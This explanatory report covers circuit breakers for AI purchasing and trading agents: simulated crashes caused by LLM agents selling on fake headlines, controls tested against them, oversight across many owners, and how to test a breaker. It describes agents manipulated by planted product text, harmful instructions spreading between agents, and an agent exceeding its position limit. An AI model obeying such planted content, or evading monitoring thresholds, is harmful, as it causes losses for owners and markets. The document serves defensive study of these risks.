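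Return rates for debits miss a common kind of fraud in which someone tricks a business into sending money, for instance with a fake invoice. Nacha added monitoring duties for such cases in 2026. Since 20 March, banks that send ACH payments and the largest businesses and processors have needed risk-based procedures for identifying payments that result from fraud, including payments that somebody authorised under false pretences. The duty has applied to smaller businesses and processors since June. Banks that receive large numbers of payments have had to monitor incoming credits since March, and other receiving banks since June. The rules don't require a check of every payment before it goes out, so a firm can comply and still discover fraud late.

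### Faster signals that stand in for the fraud rate

Some measures are available within seconds because they don't depend on anyone noticing fraud. The simplest is the number of payments from one card or to one payee. Under the EU regulation, firms can skip authentication for contactless payments of up to €50 each if the payer has made no more than five in a row since the last authentication. A thief with a stolen card can therefore take at most €250 before having to authenticate. Firms can instead limit the running total of earlier contactless payments to €150. Similar limits apply to online payments of up to €30.

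Until March 2026, the UK limited contactless payments without authentication to £100 each and either £300 in total or five payments in a row. Under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), firms can now skip authentication for any contactless payment they identify as low risk. This interrupts honest customers less often, but the maximum loss now depends on how well each firm assesses risk.

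Calder can protect itself against fake sellers by counting orders. Suppose its agents send 50 orders a day, worth £50 each, to a seller that never delivers. If Calder waited 14 days for disputes, it would lose £35,000. If it allowed a new seller only 20 orders until the first delivery arrived, it would lose £1,000. Honest new sellers would have to wait two days for more orders.

A count for each card works similarly. If each of Calder's 100 agents has its own card and makes 200 payments a day, a card normally makes about eight an hour. If payments are independent, blocking any card that reaches 25 in an hour would cause about two false blocks a year across all 100 cards. A thief who made one payment every ten seconds would reach the limit in about four minutes, though someone who spread the payments across several stolen cards could stay below it.

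Refusal rates also reveal card-number guessing, an attack Visa calls *enumeration*, in which fraudsters try many card numbers at a shop's checkout to find out which ones work. Suppose a shop normally gets 10,000 payment attempts a day, of which banks refuse 500. Fraudsters then add 2,000 guesses, and banks refuse 1,980. The refusal rate jumps from 5% to 21%, while completed sales rise by only 20. A ratio based on settled sales would hardly move, so Visa needs a separate limit for guessing, based on all attempts. That limit applies only when guesses number at least 300,000 a month and make up at least 20% of attempts. This shop would have about 60,000 guesses a month, or 17% of attempts, so it would have to detect the attack on its own.

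A high refusal rate can also come from a bank's technical problem. Suppose the shop is attacked on one day in 100, and the refusal rate jumps on 80% of those days and on 2% of ordinary days. After a jump, the chance of an attack is about 29%. That would justify asking customers for extra authentication or slowing repeated attempts, but closing the checkout would usually be wrong.

Two months after each jump in these signals, the shop can use the disputes that have arrived to check whether the jump led to more fraud, and adjust the limit. But if it blocks every suspicious payment, it will never learn how many were genuine. It could find out at limited cost by letting through a small random share, perhaps 2% of the low-value ones.

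### Fees, extra checks and outright halts

When the fraud rate is uncertain, a firm can start with a mild measure and make it stricter as evidence arrives. Visa charges fees instead of immediately banning a merchant. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, from the payment processor Checkout.com, the fees begin when a merchant or acquirer breaches a limit more than once in 12 months. The fee for each fraud report or dispute is $8 for an "excessive" merchant and $4 for an acquirer in the "above standard" range. At $8 each, the shop's 1,800 reports and disputes would cost its acquirer $14,400 for the month. The acquirer may pass the fee on to the merchant, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

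This penalty is milder than a ban, but it jumps at the limit. A merchant with 100,000 monthly sales that has breached the limit before pays nothing extra for 1,499 reports and disputes, but $12,000 for 1,500. An honest shop just below the limit might refund dishonest complaints to avoid reaching it. Charging only for reports and disputes above the limit would remove this jump.

Fees also do little to deter a merchant that plans to disappear. A fake shop that takes $100 for goods it will never send won't be put off by an $8 fee that arrives weeks later. An acquirer can protect itself by holding back part of each merchant's takings until most disputes have arrived. If it holds 10% for six months, a merchant with sales of £100,000 a month eventually has £60,000 tied up. An honest merchant gets the money back but may have to borrow in the meantime, so it makes sense for the acquirer to reduce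 the share it holds as the merchant builds up a good record.

The EU rule adds a check instead of a fee, and customers bear much of the burden. Suppose a payment firm handles €150 million a quarter in the band where it has lost its exemption, and authentication cuts fraud there from 0.10% to 0.04%. This prevents €90,000 of fraud. If the extra step makes 2% of honest customers give up, merchants lose €3 million of sales, or €300,000 of profit at a 10% margin. In money alone, the check is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.6% give up. This calculation leaves out the time fraud victims lose and the distress they suffer.

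An outright halt is most useful when it covers a single suspicious payment or payee. UK law lets payment firms delay a suspected fraudulent payment for up to 72 hours, but generally requires them to give 90 days' notice before closing a customer's account. Wrongly closing a business's account can do much more harm than wrongly delaying a payment, because the business may be unable to pay its staff.

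A full halt would cost Calder £6,000 a day, three times what it loses when the dispute rate doubles. But if new sellers receive 5% of orders and account for 80% of the extra fraud, blocking only them would cost about £300 a day and save £1,600 a day if the rise is real. That is worthwhile when the chance of a real rise is above about 19%, so Calder could reasonably block them on the 14-day figures and lift the block if later disputes showed that the rate was normal.

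## Halting groups of AI agents that trade or buy

Calder owns all its purchasing agents, so its payment service can stop them all. AI agents that trade shares or shop for the public belong to many thousands of owners, but a large number of these agents run on the same few models and read the same news. One story can make them all act at once, while each owner sees only one ordinary order. Wang and Saxena tested how this could affect a share price and which controls would prevent it.

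### Controls missing from published trading agents

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, in which language models read prices and news and decide what to trade. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the *stop-loss* (a price at which to sell and accept the loss) is a number the model writes in its report, and nothing acts on it. The paper on another design, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but QuantAgent's public code has neither.

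All seven are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, and commercial products may have better controls. Brokers also have to enforce limits on each customer's orders. But commercial products are spreading quickly. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

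Most research on trading agents measures how well an agent trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies, 80 of which had agents choose trades and measured the results. A common method is to replay past prices. An agent's orders can't change those prices, so this method can't show how hundreds of agents together would affect a market.

### How three models react to prices and headlines

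Wang and Saxena first asked three language models to manage a holding of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times. The situations varied in the recent price change (nine values, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), the company (one of three), whether the holding was new or already down 3%, and whether there was no news or one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

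| Situation | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No news, price falling, holding already down 3% | 0% | 89% after a 6% fall | Up to 33% |
| Fake press release about Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from AP's hacked account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
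| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of the holding. Changing the story to a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation made little difference. Luna usually kept its shares after the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and its stated reason was that the news needed confirmation.

Testing a model on a well-known hoax can make it look more cautious than it is. The AP tweet claimed that an explosion had injured Barack Obama. When the text included his name, Gemini sold 28% of the time and often identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. An attacker would write a new hoax, which no model would have seen in training.

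### How the agents' sales become a crash

The researchers then put between 0 and 800 agents into a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, using the probabilities measured in the first test. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought more the further it fell. The researchers ran each setting 50 times.

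Three shocks hit the market. The first was the invented report, which reached about 93% of the agents. In the second, a large investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third was an outside crash, in which somebody sold 220,000 shares over five minutes.

A short calculation explains most of the results. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price therefore stops falling when their buying matches the selling:

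fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

The large investor sells 200 shares a second, which gives a calculated fall of $2.50, compared with 2.6% in the simulation. The outside crash involves 733 shares a second, which gives a calculated fall of $9.17, compared with 9.2% in the simulation.

Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the large investor sells. But after the fake headline they sell about 112,000 in four minutes, or 467 a second, which gives a fall of $5.83. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6% on average, probably because some of the 300-share orders arrived close together and each sale moved the price more when the market was volatile.

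Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. In runs that used DeepSeek's decisions, the fake headline caused a crash 2% of the time with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every time with 300 or more. The price recovered within minutes, so investors who did not trade lost almost nothing. With 400 agents, investors whose agents sold lost 5.2% of their holdings.

The agents could also make another seller's crash worse. DeepSeek often sells when the price is falling and it has already lost money, so 400 of its agents deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. When they decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%. Luna ignores price changes that come without news, so its agents didn't deepen the crash.

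### What each control achieved

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the model:

- A *freeze* blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the market price drops unusually fast within a minute.
- *Hard limits* cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding.
- A *second-source rule* stops agents from acting on news until another source confirms it.

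They also modelled Limit Up-Limit Down, the mechanism US exchanges use to pause trading in a single stock. The table shows the average maximum price drop with 400 agents that decide as DeepSeek does.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large investor sells | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
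| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The second-source rule works against fake news but not against price falls. It can also fail because one news outlet may copy another. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the hard limits prevented all of those crashes.

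Hard limits stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash, because agents that had lost 3% could no longer sell. The limits worked less well against the headline, where 6% of runs still crashed, because the agents sold as soon as they read it, before most of them had lost anything.

The freeze did as well alone as with the hard limits. The hard limits are still worth having because an agent can lose money steadily in a market that never falls fast enough to trigger a freeze.

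The exchange pause didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the pause's reference price fell along with the share price. During the outside crash the exchange paused trading about twice per run, but the agents still made the fall deeper.

To test whether a freeze would trap investors in a share whose price should fall, the researchers cut the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

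### Why agents should freeze instead of selling

A loss limit can either stop an agent from trading or sell its shares. An ordinary stop-loss sells, which makes sense for one small investor. But in a large group with similar holdings, a 3% stop-loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses that cut the share price by more than half.

Suppose 400 agents all bought at $100 and have stop-losses at $97. Once the first sales push the price to $97, every agent sells. Each share sold in this market lowers the price by at least $0.0004, so selling all 120,000 shares in the same second would lower it by at least $48. The freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. During the outside crash, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze on.

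A trading firm that halts its agents may still need to reduce its holdings, and it can do that slowly. By the formula above, selling 120,000 shares over an hour would lower the price by only about 42 cents. The group should have one selling plan, because 400 agents with separate plans could all start selling at once.

### False halts and agents on different schedules

The freeze also interrupted normal trading. In a calm hour, it triggered 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which trade more because they buy after small falls. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could be frozen for an average of up to 24 minutes per calm hour.

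The threshold was too tight for a market with these agents. The researchers set it at three standard deviations of the price's normal one-minute movement, or at most about 23 cents. One agent selling 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents, so two such sales close together can trigger a freeze. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the hard limits also on, price falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents. A better baseline would include the agents' normal trading.

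Real agents don't all take four minutes to decide. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents. With 600 agents, however, 97% of runs crashed. Other kinds of variety had a similar effect:

| Change | Runs that crash with 200 agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
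| The headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents use a mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Investors have five different trading styles | 4% | 100% |

Variety among agents can raise the number needed to cause a crash, but a large enough group still causes one, so variety is useful alongside a halt but is a poor substitute for it.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated market has only one share, so selling can't spread to others. The traders who buy after a fall never run out of money and always value the share at $100, which makes recovery easier than it might be in a real crisis. But the market is also thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%, which would be a large move for a big company's shares. Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That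 is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, although all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

The agents are also simple, in that they follow a table of probabilities based on nine answers for each market state and always sell everything at once. Wang and Saxena tested the table by having Luna make each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 14 of 15 runs, as it did with the table. This supports using the table for one model and one kind of shock.

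None of the reported runs included a limit on the agents' combined orders. The freeze responds to the market price, which also moves when other people trade. The hard limits apply to each agent separately. An aggregate circuit breaker would instead add up what the whole group is selling.

The paper's figures suggest that such a breaker could work. In a calm hour, 400 Gemini agents trade 9.8% of their holdings, or about 200 shares a minute. After the headline they would sell about 28,000 a minute. A limit of 2,000 shares a minute would allow ten times the normal activity and would trip after about four seconds, or around seven orders. Other traders' sales would not trip it, and it could detect heavy selling by the group even in a market deep enough that the price barely moves. Nobody has tested it, and normal orders may come in larger bunches than the hourly average suggests.

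### Purchases that stay within budget

Shoppers have so far mostly used AI agents for recommendations and made the purchases themselves, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by a senior Bank of England official (Breeden, 2026). Technology and payment companies are now working to automate the purchase as well, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge or book a holiday.

Spending limits, such as the total budget in AP2, are the main protection for owners. A payment system can enforce these limits regardless of the model's output. Wang and Saxena think payment agents depend less on the model behaving well than trading agents do, because transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer.

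A budget limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't ensure that its purchases are sensible. Suppose 20,000 households each give an agent £200 a month for shopping. A fake seller writes a product description that leads the model most of them use to buy, and every agent spends £30 on an item that never arrives. Each payment is well within the household's budget, but together the households lose £600,000.

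Honest sellers can also suffer. If millions of shoppers used the same model, an update like the one that changed agents' preferences in the mock store could move a large share of sales from one company to another overnight, while every agent stayed within its budget.

Spending limits can favour the more dangerous order. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent trading options promises to buy 100 shares at $100 each if asked, and pays for the right to sell them at $95. After the fees it has received for the promise, it can lose at most $400. If someone persuades the agent not to buy the right to sell, the order costs less, but the possible loss rises to $9,900. The limit here should apply to the largest possible loss from the whole position.

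In the closest experiment on purchasing, Mohammadi simulated agents that shared one exposure limit, but they all belonged to one company. No published experiment appears to have measured a group-wide breaker on real purchases by AI agents, or on agents with several owners.

Documented incidents are also a poor guide because the best-known ones involve older software. After the AP tweet in 2013, automated trading helped to reduce the value of shares by $136 billion within minutes. Wang and Saxena found no study of how far one manipulated AI agent can move a market in which other AI agents trade.

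### Who can see the total

When agents have many owners, no owner can add up what they are all doing. Several other organisations can each see part of it.

| Organisation | What it can add up | What it misses | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Its own clients' orders and holdings | Other brokers' clients | Its clients' orders |
| Card network | Card payments to each seller, across many banks | Bank transfers, and usually what the agent bought | Card payments |
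| Model provider | Requests to its models from many companies | Whether an order went through; copies of open models that users run themselves | Access to its models |
| Regulator | Whatever it requires firms to report | Anything since the last report | The activity of firms it supervises |

A broker is in the best position to stop a sell-off, as long as enough of the agents are its clients. If one broker handled all 400 agents, it would see 28,000 shares a minute for sale instead of 200. If 100 brokers handled four agents each, a typical broker would see one sale a minute for four minutes, and none of the brokers would see anything unusual.

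The card network is better placed to spot the fake seller, because it would see 20,000 payments of £30 to a new seller even if the buyers used dozens of banks. It could hold back the money until some deliveries had arrived.

A model provider might notice a problem first, because the agents query the model before they place orders. But cutting off their access to the model wouldn't cancel orders already sent, and it would also stop agents that were doing something useful, such as disputing a fraudulent payment.

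Reid and colleagues describe this loss of control in three stages. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop any of them. In a marketplace with shared rules, it can stop only its own and has to rely on the operator to stop the rest. On the open internet there may be no operator, and some failures are beyond any one organisation's controls.

When agents send messages to each other, a harmful instruction may already have spread by the time someone stops the first faulty agent. Wang and Saxena model this spread as epidemiologists model a disease. If k agents read each message, and each has a probability p of following a harmful instruction and passing it on, one faulty agent creates k × p more on average. The instruction can keep spreading if that number is above one. With p at 10.7%, the best result among the models they cite, ten readers per message are enough to push the number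 above one, and the chance that the spread never dies out is 14%. With 20 readers, that chance is 85%. Limiting how many agents can read one message slows the spread and gives people time to stop it.

### Proposals from researchers and regulators

The most detailed proposal comes from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who suggest running agents in a controlled marketplace with several levels of circuit breaker. A mild response would raise transaction fees or limit the speed of particular agents, while the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume only after somebody had identified and contained the problem.

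To join this marketplace, each agent would need an unforgeable digital identity linked to its legal owner. The operator could then add up one owner's activity even if it was spread over hundreds of agents. The operator would also have to track any work an agent had handed to other agents, because it would otherwise continue after the first agent stopped. Tomašev and colleagues designed this for large future networks of agents and haven't tested it.

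Central banks are at an earlier stage. Breeden raised market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI trading as a research question, not a plan. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though Breeden warned this could change quickly.

The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulation in which language models manage investment portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The BIS wants to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The project was still running in June 2026. It could test a limit on the agents' combined orders, which Wang and Saxena did not include in their experiment.

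The UK's Mills Review recommended that the FCA develop a trusted framework for finance carried out by agents, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA's data chief, Rusu (2026), spoke about its plans that October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, the authority that owners give them, accountability and how agents carry out transactions. Reliable identities would make it possible to add up a group of agents' activity, but somebody would still have to set a limit on the total.

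In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. Limits on each consumer's agent would reduce individual losses, but they wouldn't have stopped the £30 purchases.

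In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), promised more attention to risks across the whole financial system. In June 2026, Democrats on a US congressional committee sent the SEC 13 questions about one such risk, AI agents that trade alike.

### Privacy, liability and the power to halt

Adding up the activity of many owners' agents requires collecting data on what each agent does. A record of everything a household's agent buys could reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Linking each agent to its legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would make such records easier to misuse.

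A breaker can often work with much less information. Brokers could report only how many shares of each company their clients' agents were selling, without naming the clients. A total can still identify a client who is the only one trading a share, so brokers could leave out totals that cover just a few clients. Leaving these out would hide little that mattered, because a crash needs hundreds of agents.

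When a firm uses agents, its legal duties stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That is clear enough when a firm halts its own agents, but it is less clear who should pay if a card network or model provider wrongly halts agents that belong to thousands of others. Breeden lists liability for mistaken and fraudulent transactions among the biggest open issues in agent payments. For similar reasons, the UK banking trade body wants clearer rules on verifying identity, as Liang (2026) reports in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*.

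Suppose 1,000 companies like Calder use the same model, and a halt costs each of them £250 an hour, or £250,000 in total. If a faulty update makes 50 of them overpay by £2,080 an hour each, halting all 1,000 saves only £104,000 an hour. A full halt is worthwhile only if at least 121 companies have the fault. Halting just the 50 companies on the faulty version would cost £12,500 an hour and still save £104,000, so the model provider needs to know which version each customer is using.

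Whoever can halt everyone's agents also has power over the market. A model provider with its own shopping service could be slow to restart a competitor's agents. An attacker who gained control of the switch could stop trade for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues list capture of shared infrastructure as a risk regulators would have to manage. Clear rules on who may order a halt, how long it can last and how owners can appeal would reduce the danger. Tomašev and colleagues also want to hide details of the monitoring from agents that could exploit them, so the exact thresholds might have to stay private.

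For trading, a freeze based on the public share price avoids much of this problem. Every broker can see the price, so each can run its own freeze without sharing client data or giving anyone a central switch. But most brokers would have to take part, because agents at the others could still sell. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the headline would cause a crash in about 2% of cases if brokers serving 300 of 400 DeepSeek agents used the freeze, and in about 92% if only half the agents were covered. A regulator could therefore require every broker to have a freeze without holding the power to trigger one itself.

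## Testing a circuit breaker, including against people who try to defeat it

Giving every broker a freeze protects a market only if the freezes work when prices fall. Calder's own breaker must also work when needed, but it may go a year or more without tripping. Calder can run five tests to find out whether it works, starting with the cheapest and safest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
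|---|---|---|
| Replay past data | How often the breaker would have interrupted normal buying | How agents and suppliers would have reacted to a halt |
| Insert faults of known size | How long each fault would run and what it would cost | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Simulate feedback | Whether a halt sets off retries or further halts | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Run silently beside the live system | Whether live data arrive complete and on time | Whether a halt would stop any orders |
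| Rehearse a halt and restart | Whether orders stop and staff can restart them | How often false halts will happen |

### Replaying past data

Suppose Calder runs 90 days of normal orders through its breaker and the breaker never trips. If the days are independent, the true rate of false halts could still be as high as about one every 30 days, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 90 days without a halt would be e^(−3), or 5%. In general, n days without a halt rule out only rates above about 3/n a day. If the breaker tripped once in the 90 days, the true rate could be as high as one every 19 days.

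The days may not be independent. If unusual buying tends to last three days, 90 days contain only about 30 separate spells. A clean replay would then be compatible with trouble in one spell out of ten, or one day in ten. The 90 days may also miss the difficult seasons. For example, a replay of April to June includes no Christmas closures or boiler failures in freezing weather.

Trying many settings on the same data makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose Calder tests 20 measures, each of which would cause a false halt every 30 days on average. Each has a 5% chance of going 90 days without a false halt, so if the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Calder can avoid this by choosing its settings on data from one period and testing them on data from another.

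A replay also must use only what Calder knew at each moment. Calder learns about a bad order two days after placing it. If the replay counts the order as bad from the day it was placed, the breaker will seem to catch a doubled error rate two days sooner than it could, and the estimated loss will be £8,000 too low.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some of the ten trading firms it examined tested their algorithms against past periods of market stress, some used invented scenarios, and some did both. The better firms added new episodes of stress to their test data soon after they happened.

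### Inserting faults of known size

Calder's records may contain no real overpayment fault, but it can simulate one. It picks a random moment in the recorded data, raises every later price by 5%, and notes when the breaker trips. Repeating this from many starting points gives a range of delays and losses. Calder should raise the prices in the original payment records and let the system recalculate the average, so that the test also covers the software that collects and processes the data.

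The table shows a useful way to report the results. Its figures are estimates for the £51 breaker, calculated by assuming that orders vary independently. Calder would replace them with its own test results.

| Overpayment | Average delay | Slowest 5% of runs | Average loss | Loss in slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18 hours | Over 24 hours | £19,000 | Over £25,000 |
| 5% | 9.3 hours | Over 13.7 hours | £19,400 | Over £28,600 |
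| 10% | 4.7 hours | Over 7 hours | £19,700 | Over £29,000 |
| 50% | 57 minutes | Over 84 minutes | £19,900 | Over £29,200 |

The average delay for the 5% fault is slightly shorter than the 9.6 hours calculated earlier, because random variation sometimes pushes the average over £51 early. The slow runs matter more to a company deciding how much cash to keep in reserve, because one time in 20 the 5% fault would cost nearly £29,000 or more.

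The report should include the misses too. A 1% overpayment raises the average to only £50.50, so the breaker wouldn't trip until chance added another 50p, which would usually take several days. Calder should also test faults in combination, such as the 5% overpayment while equipment's share of orders falls or while the price data arrive late, because a breaker that passes each test separately may fail when both faults happen together.

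Inserting a fault a thousand times into the same 90 days provides far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Even if the breaker caught the fault within a day every time, the 90 days would provide only about 90 separate one-day trials, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Simulating what happens after a halt

A test that uses recorded orders can't show how live agents would react to a halt. Suppose Calder blocks a supplier that normally gets 42 orders an hour, and the agents retry each refused order every minute. After an hour, 42 requests are waiting and the agents are making 42 extra attempts a minute. Total attempts would reach twice their normal hourly level after about 50 minutes. A limit on attempts set at that level would then halt all buying because of a problem with one supplier. A simulation would reveal this in advance, and Calder could fix it by counting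 repeated attempts at the same order only once.

A simulation depends on guesses about how agents will behave, so Calder should vary those guesses. It could have the agents retry every second or every ten minutes, or send their orders to other suppliers. In the simulated share market described earlier, stop-losses that would make sense for one investor caused a collapse when hundreds of agents used them, which no test of a single agent would have shown.

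Firms that buy their software have less control over this test. The FCA found that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. Calder could ask its vendor for the results, but the vendor won't know how Calder's payment service responds to retries.

### Running silently, then rehearsing

In a silent run, the breaker receives live data and records when it would have halted, but cannot stop anything. Thirty days is too short to show much about how often false halts will happen, but it is more useful for checking the data. Afterward, Calder can replay the same 30 days from its final records and compare the results. If the replay trips on a day when the silent breaker did not, some of the live data probably arrived late or not at all. If the silent breaker does trip, somebody still has to investigate, because the fault may be real.

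Calder can then connect the breaker to five of its 100 agents, so a mistaken block would stop only about 5% of orders. Similarly, the FCA reports that trading firms releasing a new algorithm send small pilot trades to the live market and study them closely.

The last test is a real halt. Calder should trip the breaker by feeding it high prices rather than pressing the kill switch, so that the rehearsal covers every step from the measurement to the block. Staff then follow the restart checklist and remove the false prices from the breaker's data. The main figures to record are the time from crossing the threshold to the last accepted order, and the number of orders that got through in that time. If the block takes 30 seconds, about seven orders get through at normal speed. An agent stuck in a loop and placing ten orders a second would send another 300, worth £15,000.

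An hour's halt costs Calder about £250, so four rehearsals a year would cost about £1,000 plus staff time. At least one should happen at night without warning, because a planned daytime rehearsal doesn't show whether anyone would answer the phone at 3 a.m.

### What regulators and exchanges require

The UK version of RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires a yearly self-assessment. The risk management function writes a report on the firm's algorithms, trading systems and governance. The internal audit team, if the firm has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any problems identified.

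Each year firms must also test that their trading systems and controls, including the kill switch, can withstand heavy traffic. They test at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months, without affecting live systems. That load is a good test for a busy market but may be far too low for a runaway fault. If Calder's busiest hour had 1,500 orders, the rule would require a test at 3,000. An agent stuck in a loop, placing ten orders a second, would add 36,000 an hour. At Knight, the monitor that staff were watching fell behind under this kind of load.

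A separate part of the UK text covers emergencies. The European Commission requires plans for when to use the kill switch and how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must test their emergency plans every year and periodically check that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. The rules require alerts within five seconds but set no maximum loss, so a firm could pass these tests with thresholds as loose as Merrill Lynch's.

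The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 but still had gaps. Some firms left out parts of RTS 6, and others had out-of-date policies or tested their algorithms without written procedures.

In the EU, ESMA expects firms to consider in their yearly self-assessment how AI affects their algorithms, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. ESMA set this out in a 2026 briefing, which is not binding. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* says firms must show that their controls are effective and support the settings with figures. Firms could do this with a table of delay and loss by fault size.

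In the US, the main testing duties for exchanges come from Regulation SCI. The version the SEC adopted in 2014 requires exchanges, clearing houses and similar institutions to test their backup plans at least once a year and to name the member firms that must take part. It does not cover ordinary brokers.

US exchanges also rehearse the market-wide halt. As of March 2021, the systems that distribute market data ran four tests a year, and each exchange had to join at least two, according to the MWCB Working Group. The New York Stock Exchange required its designated member firms to join one, but participation was optional for other firms. The group recommended that every exchange adopt this requirement. Under the recommendation, firms would confirm that they could receive the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards, or that they had attempted to. A firm whose attempt failed could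 still truthfully confirm that it had tried, so a record of the result would be better evidence.

### Checking that the breaker is switched on

A breaker can pass every test and still fail because somebody later turns it off. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They followed four AI agents that traded mostly cryptocurrencies between February and August 2026. The agents made simulated trades until 20 July, then began placing real orders. For each trade, the model chose a stop-loss and a profit target, and separate software carried them out.

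On 13 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration change disabled the software that carried out the stop-losses and profit targets. It stayed off until 25 August, about a third of the period with real orders. Bitcoin's two largest daily rises of the study, 7.1% and 7.3%, happened in that time. Other processes, such as those that match the firm's records to the exchange's, closed 30 positions that the agents' normal rules would have managed.

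The outage is hard to detect in the summary figures. Across the whole study, 97.5% of losses by size fell within the agents' declared stops, and the agents passed the study's test of loss control. The outage even helped one agent, whose returns added up to 9.9 percentage points with the affected trades and −4.7 without them. When the software came back on, it recorded old stops at their declared levels, which could make some losses look smaller than they were.

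All four authors work for Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that its agents follow rules. Most of the trades were simulated, and the records lack position sizes for about 89% of them, so nobody can calculate from the records how much money the outage gained or lost. The favourable results therefore need independent confirmation. The account of the outage is more credible because it goes against the company's interest, and Naja and colleagues published results with and without the affected trades.

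They also report that one agent, which was supposed to hold at most five positions at once, reached seven and stayed above its limit for 28 days. A daily comparison of positions with limits would have revealed this on the first day.

If Calder's breaker were off for 13 days while the agents overpaid by 5%, the fault would cost £650,000. The all-clear system described earlier would stop orders if the breaker crashed, but not if somebody had set the payment service to ignore the messages. Calder therefore needs a separate check of the whole chain. Once a day, a small independent program could send the breaker a high price for ten seconds and confirm that the payment service holds new orders. At one order every four seconds, this would delay two or three orders. The breaker could then be off for at most a day before somebody noticed. Running the check every hour would cut the possible extra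 loss from £50,000 to about £2,080, but would briefly delay about 55 orders a day.

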